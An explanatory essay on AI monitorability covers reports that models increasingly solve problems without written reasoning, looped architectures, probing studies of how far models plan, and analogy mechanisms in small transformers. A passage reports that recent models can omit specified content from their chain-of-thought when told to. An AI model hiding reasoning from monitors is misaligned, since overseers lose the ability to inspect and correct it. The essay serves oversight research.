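The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out steps, mathematics problems that would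 take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with at most six minutes for models tested earlier.

These minutes can't be converted into hops. A student may need 40 minutes because the key idea is hard to find, and a model that recalls a similar problem could skip most of that work. But a student can follow a chain of ten flights in well under a minute. The measurement therefore shows that a recent model can do difficult work without writing, but not how many dependent steps it can perform in a row.

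OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the improvement to lower *perplexity* and certain changes to the architecture. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without written steps.

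One such change could be looping. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as reportedly a looped transformer. A model that runs all of its 50 layers four times has an effective depth of 200. If the number of passes has a fixed maximum, the theoretical limits on fixed-depth transformers still apply. But those limits may not be very restrictive in practice, because repeated squaring needs only 20 rounds to cover a graph with a million nodes.

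The limits found in small models should therefore not be treated as upper bounds for large ones. The search depths in *The Depth Ceiling*, for example, came from training without easier examples, and they don't predict how deeply a model with better pretraining or a looped architecture could search.

Even so, a large model that can solve some problems without writing out its reasoning may still depend on the written steps when it uses them. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on language models' activations as the models wrote out their reasoning. The models mostly planned only a short distance ahead. On compositional tasks, a clear signal of the final answer appeared only near the end of the reasoning. Earlier activations sometimes contained a rough hint of the answer, but this was less accurate than the answer the model gave when asked to respond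 directly.

A model's written reasoning steps are also becoming harder to treat as a record of its procedure. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models omit things without being told to. Even when a program confirms that every written step in a path is valid, it can't check whether the model used those steps to choose its answer.

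### Looking for the same mechanism in large models

The new theorems raise a similar problem. A proof checker can confirm every line of a proof, but it can't show how the model found it. The model may have applied general rules, adapted a similar proof, or tried many approaches until one worked. One success in a thousand attempts is enough when a checker can reject the failures, whereas an algorithmic solution must be right on every input. A model could therefore prove a major theorem while using shortcuts.

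Small models can help researchers decide what to look for inside large ones. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* studies analogies between two groups with the same structure. Suppose Ana is Ben's mother in one family, and Eva is Dov's mother in another. If Ana corresponds to Eva, then Ben should correspond to Dov. A one-layer transformer first learned the facts in its training data, then how to combine them into new two-step answers, and only later how to complete new analogies.

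By then, the embeddings of the two groups had lined up. The model could get from a member of the first group to its counterpart in the second by adding roughly the same list of numbers each time:

embedding of Dov ≈ embedding of Ben + f.

The researchers tracked this alignment with *Dirichlet energy*, which is low when linked items have similar embeddings. The energy fell as the small model learned analogies during training. Large pretrained language models showed a similar pattern when given analogies in a prompt, but the energy fell from layer to layer as they processed the prompt rather than over the course of training. Testing whether the large models rely on this alignment would require an intervention such as patching.

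The same experiments show that extrapolating from model size alone is risky. Larger models were consistently better at combining two facts, but not at learning analogies. Models with a width of 64 almost never learned analogies, those with widths of 128 and 256 learned them more often, and those with a width of 512 found them harder to learn again.
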